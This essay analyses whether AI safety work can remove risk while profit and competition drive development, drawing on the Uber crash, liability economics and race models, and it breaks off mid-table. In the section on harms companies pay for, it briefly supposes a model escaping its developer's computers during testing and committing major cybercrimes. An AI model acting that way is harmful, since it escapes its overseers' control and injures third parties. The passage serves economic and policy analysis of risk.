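# Profit-driven AI development and whether safety work can remove the risk

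## The claim and its terms

A handful of private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable AI systems and compete to sell access to them. People in the field call them frontier companies. These companies, along with universities, non-profit groups and government institutes, also work on safety by training AI models to refuse dangerous requests, testing them for dangerous abilities and watching for misuse. Writers disagree about how much this work can achieve. Some trace the danger to the commercial incentives under which companies build AI, and conclude that safety work can reduce the risk but cannot remove it while those incentives remain. Others reply that safety work changes those incentives, because it can make caution cheaper, give customers something to pay for and give regulators something to enforce.

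Some people in the industry hold the first view. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reported doubts among insiders that anyone can reconcile the AI race with safety at all. People use much the same words for several different claims, so whether these insiders are right depends on which claim they mean.

### Accident, misuse and structure

In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system, but according to *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), the car had detected Herzberg early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive,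 who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. More and better engineers might have helped, but career pressure inside the company and market pressure outside it had also raised the risk, and no technical investment would have relieved either pressure.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) finished its inquiry nine months after that essay, and its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) complicates the story. The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It relabelled her several times as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and dropped the record of her movement at each change. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second, as designed. Uber told investigators that it had added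 the delay because of false alarms. Uber had also disabled the automatic brake that Volvo builds into the car. Both companies said this was because the two systems' radars shared frequencies and the brake module could not rank competing commands. When Volvo simulated the crash with its own brake working and ideal sensors, the car missed the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the human operator, who was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing factors.

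The evidence for career pressure comes from the press. In *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term*, Matousek and Bort reported, based on employees' accounts and internal documents, that the unit turned the brakes off partly to give the chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, an impressive ride. The unit had reason to fear comparison with Waymo. According to Business Insider, Uber's cars had trouble covering 13 miles between interventions by the backup driver, when Waymo was reporting more than 5,500. Business Insider later reported that Uber's leaders disputed the coverage when an employee asked them about it. On this record, career pressure plausibly contributed to Herzberg's death, alongside the documented contribution of poor safety management. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's brake available alongside its own system, which favours Zwetsloot and Dafoe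 because it shows that Uber could solve the incompatibility once it had reason to.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted people to stop sorting AI risks into only two categories, accidents and misuse. Accidents are harms from systems that behave in ways their makers did not intend, and misuse is harm from people who use a system unethically, most clearly when they mean to do damage. Both labels direct attention to the last step before the harm, a faulty system or a guilty person, and leave out structure, meaning the incentives and competitive setting in which people decide. Structure can shape how people build AI, as at Uber, and AI can also change structure. If AI made it easy to find an enemy's hidden missile submarines, a government might feel forced to strike early in a crisis, though no machine had malfunctioned and nobody had wanted a war.

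They test whether a risk is structural by imagining that one agent, such as a careless engineer or a malicious user, behaves better. If the risk falls a good deal, the agent was the problem. If it stays about the same, the risk is structural. They compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

The answer depends on who counts as the agent. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have saved Herzberg. But Uber was running a fleet of these cars with one operator in each and no dedicated safety manager, so replacing one operator would have left the fleet about as dangerous as before. Replacing the head of the unit with someone who insisted on a working backup brake would have made Uber's cars much safer, but would have done little to make other companies' cars safer.

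Suppose that one frontier company appoints a perfectly cautious chief executive, who releases nothing until the evidence shows it to be safe, even if the company loses sales. Harms specific to that company's products, such as bad medical advice from its chatbot, largely stop. The risk of a catastrophe that any frontier company could cause falls less. If five companies contribute equally to that risk and the other four carry on as before, the total falls by a fifth. It falls by less if customers and investors move to the other four and speed them up, and by more if those four slow down because they face less competition. By this test, a single company can cause both structural and non-structural harms.

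Chief executives are now asking for measures that reflect something like this reasoning. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) recounts that Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay in September 2026 calling for AI capabilities to improve more slowly, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed it. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) describes the proposal as coordination to slow progress. An executive who thought his own restraint would be enough would not need to coordinate with others.

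### Objections to the category

Clarke and Whittlestone, in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, accept the core of the idea but doubt that "structural risk" names a class of risks. Almost any harm looks partly structural once someone asks about incentives. The Uber crash involved both an accident and commercial pressure, and a flood of machine-written misinformation would need both malicious users and developers with reasons to publish their models. A category of risks in which structure matters "most" would therefore have vague edges, and they see little point in asking what fraction of AI risk is structural. They instead ask how much a change in incentives would reduce a given risk compared with other measures, which is a more tractable question. In a later comment on the post, one of them went further and called the abstraction mostly unnecessary, since things go wrong through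 malice, incompetence or incentives, and often through a mixture.

Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, thinks the large majority of the existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. To him, "accident" suggests something nobody could have foreseen, and "misuse" suggests someone malicious. He instead expects ordinary, somewhat selfish people to accept a small chance of disaster for a large personal gain.

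In reply, Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" sounds as if nobody in particular did wrong. Krueger accepted the point about rhetoric, but answered that without the word "structural" people conclude that developers need only be more careful, and overlook the incentives that push them to be less careful. Steven Byrnes defended a distinction between outcomes that designers intend and outcomes they do not, but agreed that accident and misuse do not cover everything, since two armies could each have an AI that does what its generals want, and humanity could die in the crossfire. The Uber findings suggest that both Shah's and Krueger's concerns can be met, since the NTSB could fault the company's safety culture whatever pressure its engineers were under.

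David Johnston, a commenter on the same post, came close to the claim at issue here when he argued that solving the alignment problem would deal with accidents but not structural risk. Solving it means finding a reliable way to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper whose authors include Dafoe, later defined structural risks in a similar way. It describes them as harms from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems that nobody could have prevented by changing only one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. The paper leaves these risks out of its technical plan because they often call for new norms or institutions.

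Under that definition, a risk is structural only if better engineering of one system would not have prevented it. The claim that safety work on one system cannot remove structural risk is then automatically true and gives no information about AI companies. The open questions are whether safety work that every company adopts could lower structural risk, and how much of the total risk is structural. Here, structural risk means risk that comes from the incentives and competition around a technology and that would stay about the same if any single actor behaved better. This meaning does not rule out that a technique used across the whole industry could lower it.

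### Mitigation and incentive change

Mitigation is work that makes AI systems or their use safer without changing developers' incentives. Most of the programme that Shah and colleagues lay out is mitigation: training models to refuse harmful requests, monitoring use, restricting risky abilities to vetted customers, protecting models from theft, and using AI to help supervise AI.

An incentive change is anything that alters what a developer gains or loses by being careful, such as liability for damage, a binding rule or a customer who pays for safety. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* argues for such changes on the grounds that companies act on safety because of lawsuits, fines, nervous investors and the need to keep talented staff, so a safety business with clear revenue would achieve more than altruism.

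Some work starts as mitigation and later becomes an incentive change. Suppose a research group publishes a test of how readily a model helps with cyberattacks. At first, developers use it to find and fix faults, which is mitigation. Then banks start to write a minimum score into their contracts. A developer who fails now loses sales, so the same test has become an incentive change. This shift depends on somebody with money or authority acting on the result, and there is little sign that this happens often. Wray (2026), in *AI companies shouldn't wait for failure to build safeguards*, cites Stanford University's AI Index for the finding that reporting on responsible-AI tests remains sparse compared with reporting on capability tests. If buyers insisted on responsible-AI tests, reporting on them would probably be more common.

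Either side could misuse the distinction between safety work and incentive changes. Somebody who believes that only incentives matter could relabel every successful piece of safety research as an incentive change, and somebody who believes in research could credit it with every law that mentions a test. The definitions prevent this only if people apply them to a particular effect, by asking whether risk fell because the system became safer or because carelessness became less profitable.

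### Reducing and removing

The claim that safety work cannot remove the risk is worth arguing about only if it means that safety work leaves a serious risk, one that society would not knowingly tolerate. If "remove" meant "bring to zero", the claim would be true but trivial. Engineers have not brought the chance of an aircraft crash to zero either, and few people think aviation safety has failed because of that.

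For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to judge 24 kinds of AI risk over the following five years. Over three anonymous rounds, each expert rated the risks in their own area under two scenarios, one in which organisations and governments added no new AI-specific measures and one in which they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. The experts expected these efforts to lower all 24 risks. For competitive dynamics, the risk that a race leads developers to release unsafe systems, the average estimated chance of catastrophe (for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses) fell from about 17% to 7%. But even with these efforts, the chance of catastrophe was at least 5% for every risk and above 10% for five of them, a level that would be intolerable under many risk-management frameworks.

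In these experts' opinion, the second scenario would reduce the risk but not remove it. Their figures are beliefs, and the scenario includes whatever they imagined governments doing, so it mixes mitigation with changes in incentives. If anything, the remaining risk is more striking because it persists despite both. For the same reason, nobody can credit the fall in the racing risk to safety research alone.

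### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument from incentives has six premises.

1. **Companies do not bear the full harm.** Much of the cost of an AI disaster would fall on people who neither built the system nor sold it, which economists call an externality.
2. **Competition rewards speed.** Arriving before rivals brings customers and investment, so companies race, and in some economic models, including one that the Harris School of Public Policy's *New Research Finds Competition Can Make the Race for Artificial General Intelligence* publicised, the race makes the outcome less safe.
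3. **Companies spend part of each safety gain on speed.** A driver with better brakes may drive faster. The general name is risk compensation: taking more risk because a safety measure has made the activity safer.
4. **Some harm comes from systems that work as intended.** A surveillance product that does exactly what its buyer wants can still erode everyone's privacy.
5. **Companies cannot reliably bind themselves.** Promises, charters and cautious executives give way once caution costs enough.
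6. **Profit is the cause.** The pressures above come from the pursuit of profit, as writers who blame capitalism hold, and would ease without it. *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) belongs to this family, with its warning against confusing technological problems with sociopolitical ones.

A reader can accept some of these factual claims and reject others. For example, someone who thinks that companies race recklessly, but that a state laboratory in an arms race would do the same, accepts premise 2 and rejects premise 6.

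### Three versions of the claim

The weak claim is that mitigation alone leaves serious risk as long as profit drives development. An article in Independent Australia argues along these lines that technical safeguards cannot by themselves solve a problem rooted in political economy. The middle claim is that companies respond to each safety gain by taking more risk, which cancels part of the gain. The strong claim is that no amount of mitigation reduces the risk. *Driven to Extinction* comes close to this, arguing that if one company keeps rigorous safety protocols, another will inevitably drop them.

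The three claims differ in the values they allow for *s*, the share of a safety gain that companies use up by moving faster or deploying more boldly. If *g* is the fall in risk that a safety measure would bring if companies changed nothing else, the actual fall is (1 − *s*) × *g*. Suppose a measure would cut the chance of a disaster from 10% to 4%, making *g* 6 points. If companies use up a third of the gain, the chance falls only to 6%, and if they use up all of it, the chance stays at 10%. Under the middle claim, *s* is between zero and one. Under the strong claim, it is one or higher. The weak claim is compatible with any value, including zero.

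So the stronger of these three claims do not always imply the weaker ones. The middle claim can be true while the weak claim is false. If companies use up half of every gain, twice as much mitigation may still bring the risk down to a tolerable level, and the right conclusion would be to do more safety work. The weak claim can also be true when companies use up none of the gain, because mitigation does not reach some serious harms.

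The weak and middle claims also depend on different premises. There are two arguments for the weak claim, and a critic has to answer both. The first needs only premise 4, provided that the harm from systems working as intended is serious. The second needs a motive to underspend on safety, which can come from either harm the company doesn't pay for (premise 1) or the reward for speed (premise 2). It also needs premise 5, because a company able to bind itself could spend enough despite that motive. The middle claim depends on premise 3, and harm from systems that work as intended has no bearing on it. It needs premise 5 as well, because a company that could hold itself to a fixed level of caution would keep the whole gain.

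The strong claim is much harder to support with the same arguments. Companies would have to offset the entire safety gain from every measure, and no company's self-restraint could ever make a lasting difference to the total risk. The existence of harm that mitigation cannot reach is not enough to establish the claim, because it only sets a minimum level of risk, and any risk above that minimum could still be reduced. A single safety measure that lastingly lowered the total risk in a profit-driven AI industry would refute the claim.

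Without premise 6, any of the three could still be true of AI development as it now stands, but the words "while profit drives development" would not explain why, and removing profit would not change the risk.

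## Harms that companies do not pay for

The first premise of the argument from incentives is that much of the harm from an AI disaster would be an externality, meaning that it would fall on people outside the company that caused it. Pollution is the textbook case. When a factory owner pours waste into a river, the owner saves the cost of disposal and the people downstream lose their fish. The owner has no financial reason to consider that loss, and so pours out more waste than someone who had to bear it would. O’Reilly (2024), in *To understand the risks posed by AI, follow the money*, argued that this is the one class of AI risk that people can generally know in advance, because anyone can look at how a company makes money and see where its interests differ from the public's, whereas forecasts about new technologies are usually wrong.

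Economists consider a safety precaution justified if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents, which is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability (Shavell, 2000, *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*). A company that had to pay for all the harm it caused would follow this rule out of self-interest. Whether AI companies spend too little on safety therefore depends on how much of each kind of harm they end up paying for.

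### A firm cannot lose more than it owns

Courts can make a company pay its victims for some of the harm it causes. But a company that owes more than it owns goes bankrupt, and the victims bear the rest of the loss. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage will act as if the damage were only $30,000, because that is the most they can lose.

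In Shavell's model, a firm spends *x* on care, which reduces the chance of an accident to *p*(*x*). If an accident would cause harm *L*, the best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × *L*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. If a firm's assets, *A*, are smaller than *L*, and it has to pay for any accident it causes and cares only about its average financial result, it minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × *A* instead. The smaller its assets, the less care it takes, and below a certain point it takes none.

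Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI firm is worth $1 trillion and its systems could cause a disaster costing $20 trillion. A safety measure would lower the yearly chance of this disaster from 0.5% to 0.4%. The measure is worth 0.1% of $20 trillion, or $20 billion a year, to society. It is worth only $1 billion a year to the firm's owners, because they can lose no more than their $1 trillion. If the measure costs the firm $5 billion a year, adopting it would make society $15 billion a year better off but leave the owners $4 billion a year worse off.

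The owners can understand the danger perfectly and still reject the measure. They value the measure at a twentieth of its worth to society because the firm is worth a twentieth of the harm. This ratio is the same whatever the probability of the harm, so better forecasts of the risk would not close the gap.

The gap can also exist for smaller harms if victims struggle to prove who caused them. The table uses the same invented firm and the same cut of 0.1 percentage points.

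| Size of the harm | Chance that the firm has to pay | Yearly value of the measure to society | Yearly value to the owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | 100% | $500 million | $500 million |
| $0.5 trillion | 10% | $500 million | $50 million |
| $20 trillion | 100% | $20 billion | $1 billion |
| $20 trillion | 10% | $20 billion | $100 million |

Only in the top row do the owners have the right incentive.

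Shavell distinguished how carefully a firm carries out a risky activity from whether it should carry it out at all. His example was an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in damage, only because it can lose no more than those assets. In the invented case, a 0.4% yearly chance of disaster remains even after the firm adopts the safety measure. The expected harm is $80 billion a year, but the owners count only $4 billion of it, so they would go ahead with a project that earned them $10 billion a year.

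AI also brings benefits to people who don't pay for them, and those benefits could exceed $80 billion, so the project may still be good overall. Either way, a safety measure that doesn't reduce the benefits is worth having, but the owners would still reject it.

The gap in care narrows if the firm has to pay only when it was negligent, meaning that it took less care than the law required. Suppose that a court would consider it negligent to go without the safety measure. Adopting the measure would then free the owners from the whole 0.5% yearly chance of losing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $5 billion. They would pay up to $5 billion for it, five times as much as before, which is why Shavell found the problem less pronounced under a negligence rule. However, the court has to know what proper care looks like, which is hard to determine for a technology this new. A firm that meets the standard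 also pays nothing towards the remaining $80 billion of expected harm.

### Whether AI companies are judgment-proof

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which AI companies could survive a $20 billion bill, roughly the most insurance any company can buy on the commercial market. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, with net assets in the hundreds of billions each. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, because their value lay mostly in algorithms, brands and staff, which creditors cannot readily sell. OpenAI and Anthropic fell in between, since they might have persuaded investors to put up the money.

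Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, and so has a commercial interest in problems that insurance can fix. Yet Trout concludes in the article, contrary to Trout's earlier work, that other pressures, including the race for market share, distort the leading companies' incentives more than judgment-proofness (being unable to pay in full for the harm they cause) does.

That conclusion depends heavily on the figure of $20 billion, which Trout took from the limits of the insurance market, not from an estimate of the damage AI could do. No company on the list could pay in full for a harm of $20 trillion. Anthropic seems to have harms well beyond $20 billion in mind. It told investors in the filing for its initial public offering that no single insurer could cover a catastrophic AI incident, and that the whole insurance industry might not be able to either (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1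 risk factors include human extinction*). Trout puts the spare capital of all US property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion, so a $20 trillion disaster would cost about 18 times that amount.

Trout also doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. The basic model counts only a firm's present financial assets, leaving out future profits and everything people value besides money. The invented example accounts for future profits by using the firm's market value, which includes them. Non-financial motives are harder to include. An executive who thinks a catastrophe might kill them has a strong personal reason for caution, but most of the harm would still fall on the many other people who could die.

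There is fairly good evidence from outside AI that judgment-proof firms take less care. Trout cites studies of environmental damage that found a strong effect, and one that found better outcomes where firms had to carry insurance. However, a firm heading for bankruptcy may spend freely on safety, since its victims would otherwise take the money. This matters less the rarer the accident, so it does little to ease concern about catastrophes.

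AI companies also impose externalities on each other. When one company pays for safety research, its competitors can often use the results for free, so each has a reason to spend less than the research is worth to all of them together. They also share a reputation, so a company that causes a serious incident bears only part of the reputational damage. Trout compares a future AI disaster to the 1979 Three Mile Island reactor accident in Pennsylvania, because it would damage the standing of companies that had nothing to do with it. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reported that Anthropic warned investors of the same danger from a serious incident involving anyone's frontier AI, even if its own models were not the cause.

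Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that Anthropic's IPO filing says little about the risks to everybody else. This is weak evidence of indifference, because the law requires companies selling shares to disclose what could hurt investors, and even a public-spirited company would have written a similar document. The filing is more useful for showing how harm to outsiders can become a cost for Anthropic. In the passage Ortutay quotes about models developing too fast for adequate safety measures, the company lists regulatory intervention and damage to its reputation as possible consequences. Both depend on somebody noticing the harm and connecting it with the company.

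### Market failure in the International AI Safety Report

A market failure occurs when companies that each pursue profit leave society worse off than it could have been. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists market failures among four kinds of obstacle to managing AI risk. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, including some nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations.

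According to Bengio and colleagues, companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. If a harm costs a million people $10 each, hardly any of them will sue. If it takes ten years to appear, the executives who could have prevented it may have left. And if nobody can tell which company's model was responsible, no company has much reason to expect to pay damages.

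AI systems can harm third parties. For example, people use some of them to make sexual images of others without their consent. The victims are not customers, but they suffer psychological and social harm that is not included in the company's development costs.

Victims can in principle already seek compensation through the courts, but Bengio and colleagues doubt whether existing law suits general-purpose AI. Responsibility for a single harm may be spread across the model's developer, the company that built an application on the model, the company that deployed the application and the user. Victims may also struggle to trace the harm to a particular design choice, partly because companies do not fully disclose how they manage risk. The growing use of AI agents, which act with less human oversight, makes it even less clear who should pay.

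They acknowledge that the evidence is limited. They write that market dynamics "may" create a mismatch between companies' incentives and the best level of safety for society, but they do not estimate its size. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is little evidence about how well these work in the long run. The misuse of AI to make intimate images is well documented, but systematic data on how common and severe it is remains limited. They also say it is unclear how the problems with liability will play out in practice.

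The size of the harms is unknown partly because the companies that cause them also hold much of the information needed to measure them. This missing information leaves the size uncertain, but it isn't evidence that the harms are large. Economic theory and the known cases support the claim that companies will spend too little on preventing harms to outsiders, but they don't show whether the shortfall is 5% or 95%.

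### When someone in the supply chain pays

If companies neglect safety because they don't pay for harms, they should invest in it when they do pay. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled a market of this kind, in which one company provides an AI model to several competing businesses. These could be travel agencies that use the model as a chatbot for customers. The chatbot saves them money but sometimes makes mistakes, such as giving unqualified legal advice to a traveller who asks about cancelling a booking.

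The companies make their decisions in this order:

1. The provider chooses how much to invest in making the model safer.
2. Each client firm bargains separately with the provider over the fee for using it.
3. Each client firm decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes.
4. The client firms compete for consumers by choosing how much to sell.

When the model makes a mistake, only the client firm faces fines or a damaged reputation. The provider still has a reason to invest in safety, because clients will pay a higher fee for a model that causes them less trouble.

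Tsoy found that the client firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take business from its competitors. Taking that business benefits the agency but not the industry as a whole. If five firms sell services that are halfway between unrelated and interchangeable, Tsoy's formulas imply that each firm values a cut in its own accident costs about 2.3 times as much as the industry would.

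However, the industry's profit is a low standard because it leaves out the benefits to consumers. With those included, the same five firms value the cut at about 93% of what it is worth, so they invest slightly too little. Eight such firms would invest slightly too much. Adding competitors doesn't always make products safer, though, because it also reduces each firm's profits, and Tsoy found that stronger competition can lower the total invested in safety.

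The provider has already spent the money on safety by the time it bargains over fees, and its clients keep part of the gain. If it charges a flat subscription and has equal bargaining power, it gets back 50 cents for each dollar of benefit to its clients. The clients would pay jointly for a safer model, but they negotiate separately and have no way to arrange it. As a result, the provider may invest too little in safety. Tsoy does not find that it always will, because rivalry between clients raises what they are willing to pay for safety.

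If a provider spends too little on safety training while its clients are still adding their own, the clients make up the shortfall. The product ends up equally safe, but the clients duplicate each other's work. Extra effort by the provider wouldn't make the product safer, because the clients would cut back by the same amount. The provider's underspending makes the product less safe only when the provider is doing all the safety training.

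Real client firms can choose between several providers. Tsoy argues that this choice would lower fees without changing investment in safety, as long as switching providers is costly.

Tsoy's model covers everyday errors and explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks, which do not fit its central assumptions. The model assumes that accidents are frequent, fairly small mistakes that become predictably rarer as developers add training data, that their cost rises in proportion to use, and that the client firm can always pay it. A catastrophe might happen once, with no earlier ones to learn from, and could bankrupt both the client and the provider. The model also omits people who neither sell nor buy the product, even in the extension that counts uncompensated harm to consumers. It is theoretical, and Tsoy did not test it on data about what companies spend. It gives good reason to expect competition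 to improve safety only when somebody in the supply chain pays for accidents.

### Which harms companies already pay to prevent

Trout makes a similar distinction in the wider economics of accidents, between harms to customers and harms to third parties. Companies have a reason to protect their customers even without the threat of a lawsuit, because people pay more for products they believe are safe. When products are very similar, companies may compete so hard on safety that they spend more on it than it is worth. Third parties have no such influence on a company because they don't buy its product.

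A company can also avoid paying for harm to its own customers if they cannot see the harm. O'Reilly gives the example of Amazon, where shoppers tend to click on the products at the top of the page. On average, the sponsored products they clicked on most cost 17% more than the best results and were ranked 33% lower by Amazon's own algorithms. Amazon said that this research overstated limited data. If the finding is right, millions of customers got a worse deal but stayed, because they could not easily compare the products they were shown with the alternatives.

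Even when a harm is visible, the company responsible may be unable or unwilling to pay for it. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services*, a 2026 paper on insurance for AI legal services, describes a market of young companies with little money, many of which limit their liability in their terms of service. Their customers often turn to AI because they cannot afford a lawyer, so they cannot afford to sue either. As a result, a firm can avoid paying even for ordinary mistakes.

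Companies therefore already have a commercial reason to prevent harms that customers suffer and notice, that people can trace to the product, and that the company is able to pay for. For example, if a coding agent deletes a client's files, the client will complain and may take its business elsewhere. Trout gives an example at the other extreme, in which a model escapes from the company's computers during testing and commits major cybercrimes. The victims never bought anything from the company and may not find out whose model it was. Other harms fall in between because they begin with a customer and spread, as when a coding agent introduces a bug into software that much of the economy relies on. The customer will hold the developer to account for the customer's own losses, but these may be a small part of the total.

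Spending on customer safety can protect other people as well. Businesses want AI agents that follow instructions and stay within their permissions, and such agents are also less likely to break into a stranger's computer. This overlap could be large, but it doesn't extend to measures that customers have no use for, such as testing a model for dangers that would affect only third parties, or withholding a model that customers are eager to buy. When harm is diffuse, delayed, borne by outsiders or greater than the company's total value, the company's own losses can be a small fraction of the damage. Unless the law or public pressure increases those losses, any further safety spending depends on how much the company's leaders care about the people who would be hurt.

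## Competition to be first

Even selfish company leaders have a reason to prevent a catastrophe that would ruin their own company. The second premise of the argument from incentives is that competition still discourages caution, because a company that slows down loses ground to rivals that don't, and the catastrophe may happen anyway. Nobody has observed such a race from start to finish, so most of the evidence comes from economic models, along with an experiment in which members of the public acted as competing companies.

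### The original race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI and takes the whole prize. The AI then works with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

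Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each loser, where *e* is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A company can have an enmity of 1 without being hostile to its rivals, if its shareholders would get nothing from a rival's success.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, and one of the *n* teams slightly lowers its safety level, *s*. Its chance of winning rises by 1/*μ* for each unit of safety it gives up, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has only added to its own risk of disaster. Teams keep lowering safety until the expected gain equals the expected loss from the added risk, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, they stay at complete safety.

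With two teams, *μ* = 1 and the highest enmity, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Halving the enmity lowers the risk to zero with two teams and 60% with five. If teams can see each other's capabilities, the two-team risk at the highest enmity rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a rival close behind can take few precautions without losing its lead.

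Every team here would lose everything in the disaster, but they still cut corners because losing the race would also hurt them. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) shows this more clearly by letting the winner give away part of the prize. If the winner has pledged half of it to causes that all the companies value as much as their own profits, enmity in effect halves, and the 67% falls to 42%.

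The model shows that a race can have this effect, but not that AI companies are in one. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that precautions slow a team down and that a single winner takes everything. The teams in the model also choose a safety level once and never react to what happens next.

### Racing towards a bad outcome

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) found that a company might race even if it expected the result to be bad for itself. In the paper's model, firms divide scarce resources between speed, which raises their chance of reaching artificial general intelligence first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom. When there are few firms, each expects to gain from reaching the goal, but above a critical number, each expects to lose and races anyway.

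An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a company would lose 100 units in a catastrophe, and its rivals already create a 30% chance of one. If the company stays out of the race, its expected loss is 30. If it joins, the chance of catastrophe rises to 32%, but the company gets a one-in-three chance of a prize worth 15 if no catastrophe happens. Its expected loss is then 28.6, so it joins, although it would much prefer that nobody raced.

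The result changes if the company adds a lot to the danger. If joining raised the chance of catastrophe to 40%, the company would expect to lose 37 and would stay out. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which is mainly about states, argues by contrast that a shared catastrophe cancels out of the decision, so players race however terrible it would be. That can be right only if one player's restraint doesn't make the catastrophe less likely. If restraint does help, a shared danger can slow companies down. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) found that a high enough risk can lead even self-interested firms to hold back.

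Bueno de Mesquita suggested to UChicago Harris, the policy school where he is dean, that this kind of race could explain why AI executives ask for regulation while investing billions in development. A rule that binds every company relieves them of the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. The executives who called for slower progress in September 2026 fit this explanation. But Fudenberg and Koh note that critics warn government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established firms, and a company seeking that protection would also ask for rules. The calls are therefore only weak evidence that competition forces companies to go faster than they want.

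### The price of a month's delay

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) quantifies this pressure for a hypothetical period of rapid progress called the takeoff period. It begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each company in the model divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. Gan fixes the safety share at 5%, so a company sets its speed by choosing how much goes to capability research. If any company causes a catastrophe, all of them lose everything. Otherwise, one wins a commercial prize, and companies that arrive earlier have better odds.

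Delay lets safety researchers learn more before each new level of capability arrives, but it also means the world spends more months living with dangerous systems. In Gan's baseline, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64%, so delay is usually worthwhile. The case for delay depends on mitigation that works. If safety research taught nobody anything, delay would only prolong the exposure, and companies would not slow down, whether they were racing or under a common rule.

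Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard, which is the monthly risk added up over the whole period. A risk of 1% a month for a year adds up to 12%, which gives about an 11% probability of catastrophe. The value of a month is the amount by which this total would fall if every company took a month longer. A racing company accepts another month of delay only if that value is at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

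Gan calls this the hurdle. Its symbols have the following meanings:

- ***N*** is the number of companies, here 3.
- ***r*** is the monthly discount rate, here 0.25%. A payoff that arrives a month later is worth that much less.
- ***κ*** (kappa) is how strongly the market rewards a head start, here 0.075 a month. A company's odds against a rival grow by a factor of about 1.08 for each month it is ahead, and by 2.5 for a year. With a one-year lead over two level rivals, it wins the prize 55% of the time instead of a third of the time.
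- ***π*** is the prize's share of everything the industry is worth at the end, here 0.5. The other half belongs to the three companies equally, whoever wins.

For one company, a month's delay lowers the expected payoff by 0.25% through discounting. Worse odds of winning the prize lower it by another 2.5%, which is *κ*(*N* − 1)*π* divided by *N*, for a total of 2.75%. The danger falls by only a third of the value of a month, because the other two companies haven't slowed down. The company therefore accepts the delay only if the value of a month is at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%.

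Of the same 8.3%, discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points. The externality accounts for another 0.50, since each company ignores how its own speed affects the other two. The contest for the prize accounts for the remaining 7.5.

If a common rule makes every company delay by a month, no company's odds of being first change, and the danger falls by the full value of that month. The delay is then worthwhile if its benefit exceeds the discount rate of 0.25%. Without the rule, a racing company would need the benefit to be 33 times as large before it accepted the delay.

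### Gan's scenarios

The more computing power companies put into capability research, the more valuable an extra month becomes. They speed up until that value reaches their hurdle. Gan's results for different scenarios were as follows.

| Scenario | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
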